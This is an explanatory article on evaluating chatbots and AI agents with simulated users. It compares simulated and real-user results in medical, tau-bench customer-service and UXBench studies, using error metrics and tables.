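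Bean and colleagues then tested whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for real participants. For each model, they fitted a line relating real accuracy to simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that real accuracy rises by one point for each extra point of simulated accuracy. For choosing the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming a relevant condition, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so simulated accuracy did not usefully predict which scenarios real participants would find hard.

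The slopes for the course of action suggest that the simulation may have been of some use for finding the hardest decisions, though not for estimating how many people would get them right. Most of the simulated scores were either 0 or 100%, so a slope of 0.33 means that real participants were about 33 percentage points more accurate in scenarios where simulated patients were always right than in those where they were always wrong. The margin of error is 25 points either way because there were only ten scenarios.

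The simulated patients probably scored high partly because GPT-4o could relay almost all of a written case, while many real participants left out important symptoms. GPT-4o also has medical knowledge, regardless of its instructions, and may have used it to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. Reading the simulated patients' first messages, as the researchers did for 30 real participants, would show how much of the difference came from fuller descriptions.

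### A simulator trained on ChatBench

Chang and colleagues tried to make a simulator more realistic by training it on real conversations. The simulator, based on GPT-4o, first reads a multiple-choice question and writes an opening message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either sends another message or, if the conversation has settled the question, chooses an answer.

The researchers fine-tuned the simulator by training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. A conversation with three user messages gave four examples, one for each message and one for the participant's final choice. They used the conversations about 237 of the 396 questions for training and held back the other 159. The simulator then had ten new conversations with each chatbot about each of those 159 questions. The table compares the results with real users' accuracy on the questions that at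 least five people had answered.

| Method | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: average error | Llama: correlation | Llama: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-only benchmark | 0.30 | 31 points | 0.21 | 40 points |
| Free-text benchmark | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

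Before training, the simulator rarely reproduced human mistakes and got far too many questions right every time. Its results correlated less with real users' accuracy than those of the free-text benchmark, which involves no user. Adding an untrained simulated user therefore made the test less informative about which questions real users would get right.

Training raised the correlation by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama. The trained simulator was clearly better than the free-text benchmark for GPT-4o but only slightly better for Llama (0.65 versus 0.61). Developers who already have a free-text benchmark may therefore gain less from a trained simulator than these increases imply.

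Some of the remaining error is noise that even a perfect simulator would have. Suppose 75% of all possible users would get a question right, and researchers compare eight users' answers with ten runs of a perfect simulator. The two observed accuracies would differ by about 16 percentage points on average through chance alone. The difference would be smaller for questions that nearly everyone gets right. Errors on single questions also partly cancel out when researchers average over many questions.

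A bigger limitation is that only the questions were new to the simulator. The five subjects and two chatbots were the same as in its training data. The test doesn't show whether the simulator could predict how people would do with a new chatbot, which is what a developer would most want to know.

### Simulated customers

Two studies in 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. One of them, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

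The simulators made the agent's job easier by giving more information at once and objecting less when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. But the agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than it did with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for their role.

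Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of the shopping tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those on which the agent had failed in all five simulated conversations to those on which it had succeeded in all five. To measure how far a simulator's results differ from people's, both teams used

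E = Σ (n_b/N) × |simulated success_b − real success_b|

where b is a difficulty level, n_b is the number of tasks or conversations at that level and N is the total.

The average success rate on these 18 tasks was 50% with simulated customers, because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and 45.2% with US participants. E was 15 points, larger than the 4.8-point difference between the averages, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the averages. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on the tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and with 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

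The selection of tasks explains some of the surprising success on the hardest ones. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably failed by chance. The same effect can't easily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, because chance would tend to move results towards the average of about 50%, not below it.

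The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. On all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the simulator and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 was. The simulation was less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often. E was 20.3 points for them and 11.7 points for US speakers of Standard American English.

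Simulated conversations can also point developers to the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. With real people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the customer alone for 62.2%. A developer who read only the simulated failures might concentrate on the agent's errors and overlook the need to help customers who misunderstand or leave something out.

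Even when the customers were real people, the results of τ-bench's scoring program often differed from their opinions of whether the task had succeeded. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Either judgement can be wrong, because the program can reject a valid alternative solution and a customer can't see whether the agent changed the database correctly.

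### Realistic conversation and realistic results

Making a simulator sound more human doesn't necessarily make its results more accurate. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more human, but E rose from 18 to 29 points on 50 tasks.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found a similar mismatch when they compared several methods using conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulator, one method's detailed personas were the hardest for an automatic judge to tell from people. But the agent's overall success rate with these personas differed from its rate with real customers by 22 points, compared with 9 points for a plain simulator that had no persona and was easy to recognise. A persona can change how cooperative the simulated customer is, and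 so make the task easier or harder than it is with real people.

Training a model to simulate users can bring its results closer to those from real people. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an E of 6.9 points on τ-bench for a small model trained this way, compared with 18.8 points for GPT-5.5. Separate groups of people in Zhou and colleagues' study differed by about 8 points, so the trained simulator may match people's results about as closely as another group of people would. This is strong evidence that the simulator can estimate success rates on these tasks, but it doesn't establish that it would rank different agents correctly.

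### UXBench: test items from real feedback

Researchers can also build a benchmark from users' past reactions. For *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extracted 7,400 test items from more than 70,000 logs of conversations with a popular Chinese AI assistant, and tested 26 models on them. Many of the researchers work for the technology company Tencent. The benchmark has three tasks.

| Task | Items | What the model must do | Best of the 26 models |
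|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 2,000 | Predict whether the user reacted well or badly to a reply | 75.3% correct |
| Eval | 4,900 | Write a new reply where the original got negative feedback | 57.1% rated good |
| Recovery | 500 | Respond to a user's complaint | 12.8% rated good |

In the first task, the models too often predicted that users had liked a reply. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate, recognised 89.1% of the replies that users had liked but only 61.5% of those they had disliked. DeepSeek V3 recognised 11.6% of the disliked replies.

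Users never saw the new replies in the other two tasks. The researchers trained an automatic judge on about 17,000 other conversations with feedback to predict whether users would have liked these replies. On the first task, the judge was 77.2% accurate and mistook 27.6% of disliked replies for liked ones. If it made the same mistakes in the recovery task, a model would score 27.6% even if users disliked all its replies. Since the best model scored only 12.8%, the judge must be much stricter there, and its accuracy on that task is unknown. Five experts preferred the reply the judge had rated good in 83.3% of 30 pairs, but they were not the users who had complained.

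Newer models tended to score higher on the second task, with a rank correlation of 0.52 between release date and score among 16 models. The interval for this correlation is wide, from 0.02 to 0.85, so it is unclear how strongly progress in AI and predicted user satisfaction are correlated.

### What feedback signals miss

Few people press the feedback buttons. Hong and colleagues found only 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 conversations, or 0.16%, so they also looked for indirect signs of dissatisfaction, such as a follow-up message sent too soon for the user to have read the reply. The most common signs were repeated questions (10,337) and rephrased ones (4,773). These signs are ambiguous, since a repeated request may mean that the answer was bad or that the user wants another version of a poem they enjoyed.

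Like satisfaction ratings, feedback records only what the user noticed, so a confident but wrong diagnosis may still get a "like". People who leave without reacting may be satisfied or may have given up.

The test items also depend on which assistant produced the logs. For the second task, the researchers selected conversations in which users were dissatisfied with that assistant's reply. This tests whether other models avoid the same failures, but it can miss failures that only those models have. The logs came from users who had agreed to share their data with one Chinese service, and other users may have different complaints.

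### When a simulator is good enough

Simulators are easiest to justify when developers need to compare many systems quickly. Dou and colleagues gave their simulators profiles of real users, covering habits such as message length and feedback style. With these profiles, the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. The researchers consider simulators with such profiles a practical alternative to human evaluation.

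The correlations overstate how reliably the simulator can compare similar assistants. In document writing, people rated all the assistants about equally except two weak ones, so the 0.70 correlation may come partly from the simulator separating those two from the rest. When the researchers used the simulator to test 18 assistants, ten had interaction scores between 9.02 and 9.10 out of 10. The profiles also came from the same conversations that supplied the human ratings, and a developer with a new product has no such conversations. *KnowSim* (2026), which models what the user knows, matched human results on the direction of a difference in 73% of comparisons on maths questions and 74% on expert questions, where chance would give 50%.

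A simulated user that is easier to help than real people can rank systems wrongly if it raises some systems' scores more than others'. In the rail-refund example, 40 of 100 people forgot to mention the used half of the ticket, which cut the chatbot's right answers from 90 to 54. Suppose a rival is right only 85% of the time when it has every fact, but it asks about the ticket, and 30 of the 40 forgetful people then remember. Now 90 people give it every fact, and about 77 of them get a right answer (90 × 0.85). A simulated user that mentions everything at the start would rank the original first, 90 to 85, although real users would get more right answers from the rival, 77 to 54.

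Evaluators can tell a simulated user to forget things, or to provoke bad behaviour as in ImpactBench, but real people also do things that nobody scripted. One participant in the Oxford trial seems to have withheld information so they could check the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

Training simulators on real conversations may help them handle unfamiliar situations. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) had people shop for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately confusing one, and examined whether simulators reacted to the confusing one as people did. Simulators that drew on real conversations adapted more realistically than one that relied on a prompt alone, but all still differed noticeably from people.

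The two τ-bench studies with people each tested only one agent, so they can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents first, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This seems reasonable for routine comparisons, such as checking that a minor update hasn't made an agent worse. Simulator results need to be checked against people again if a change affects what users have to say or notice, as when a chatbot starts asking questions, or if the product reaches a new group of users.
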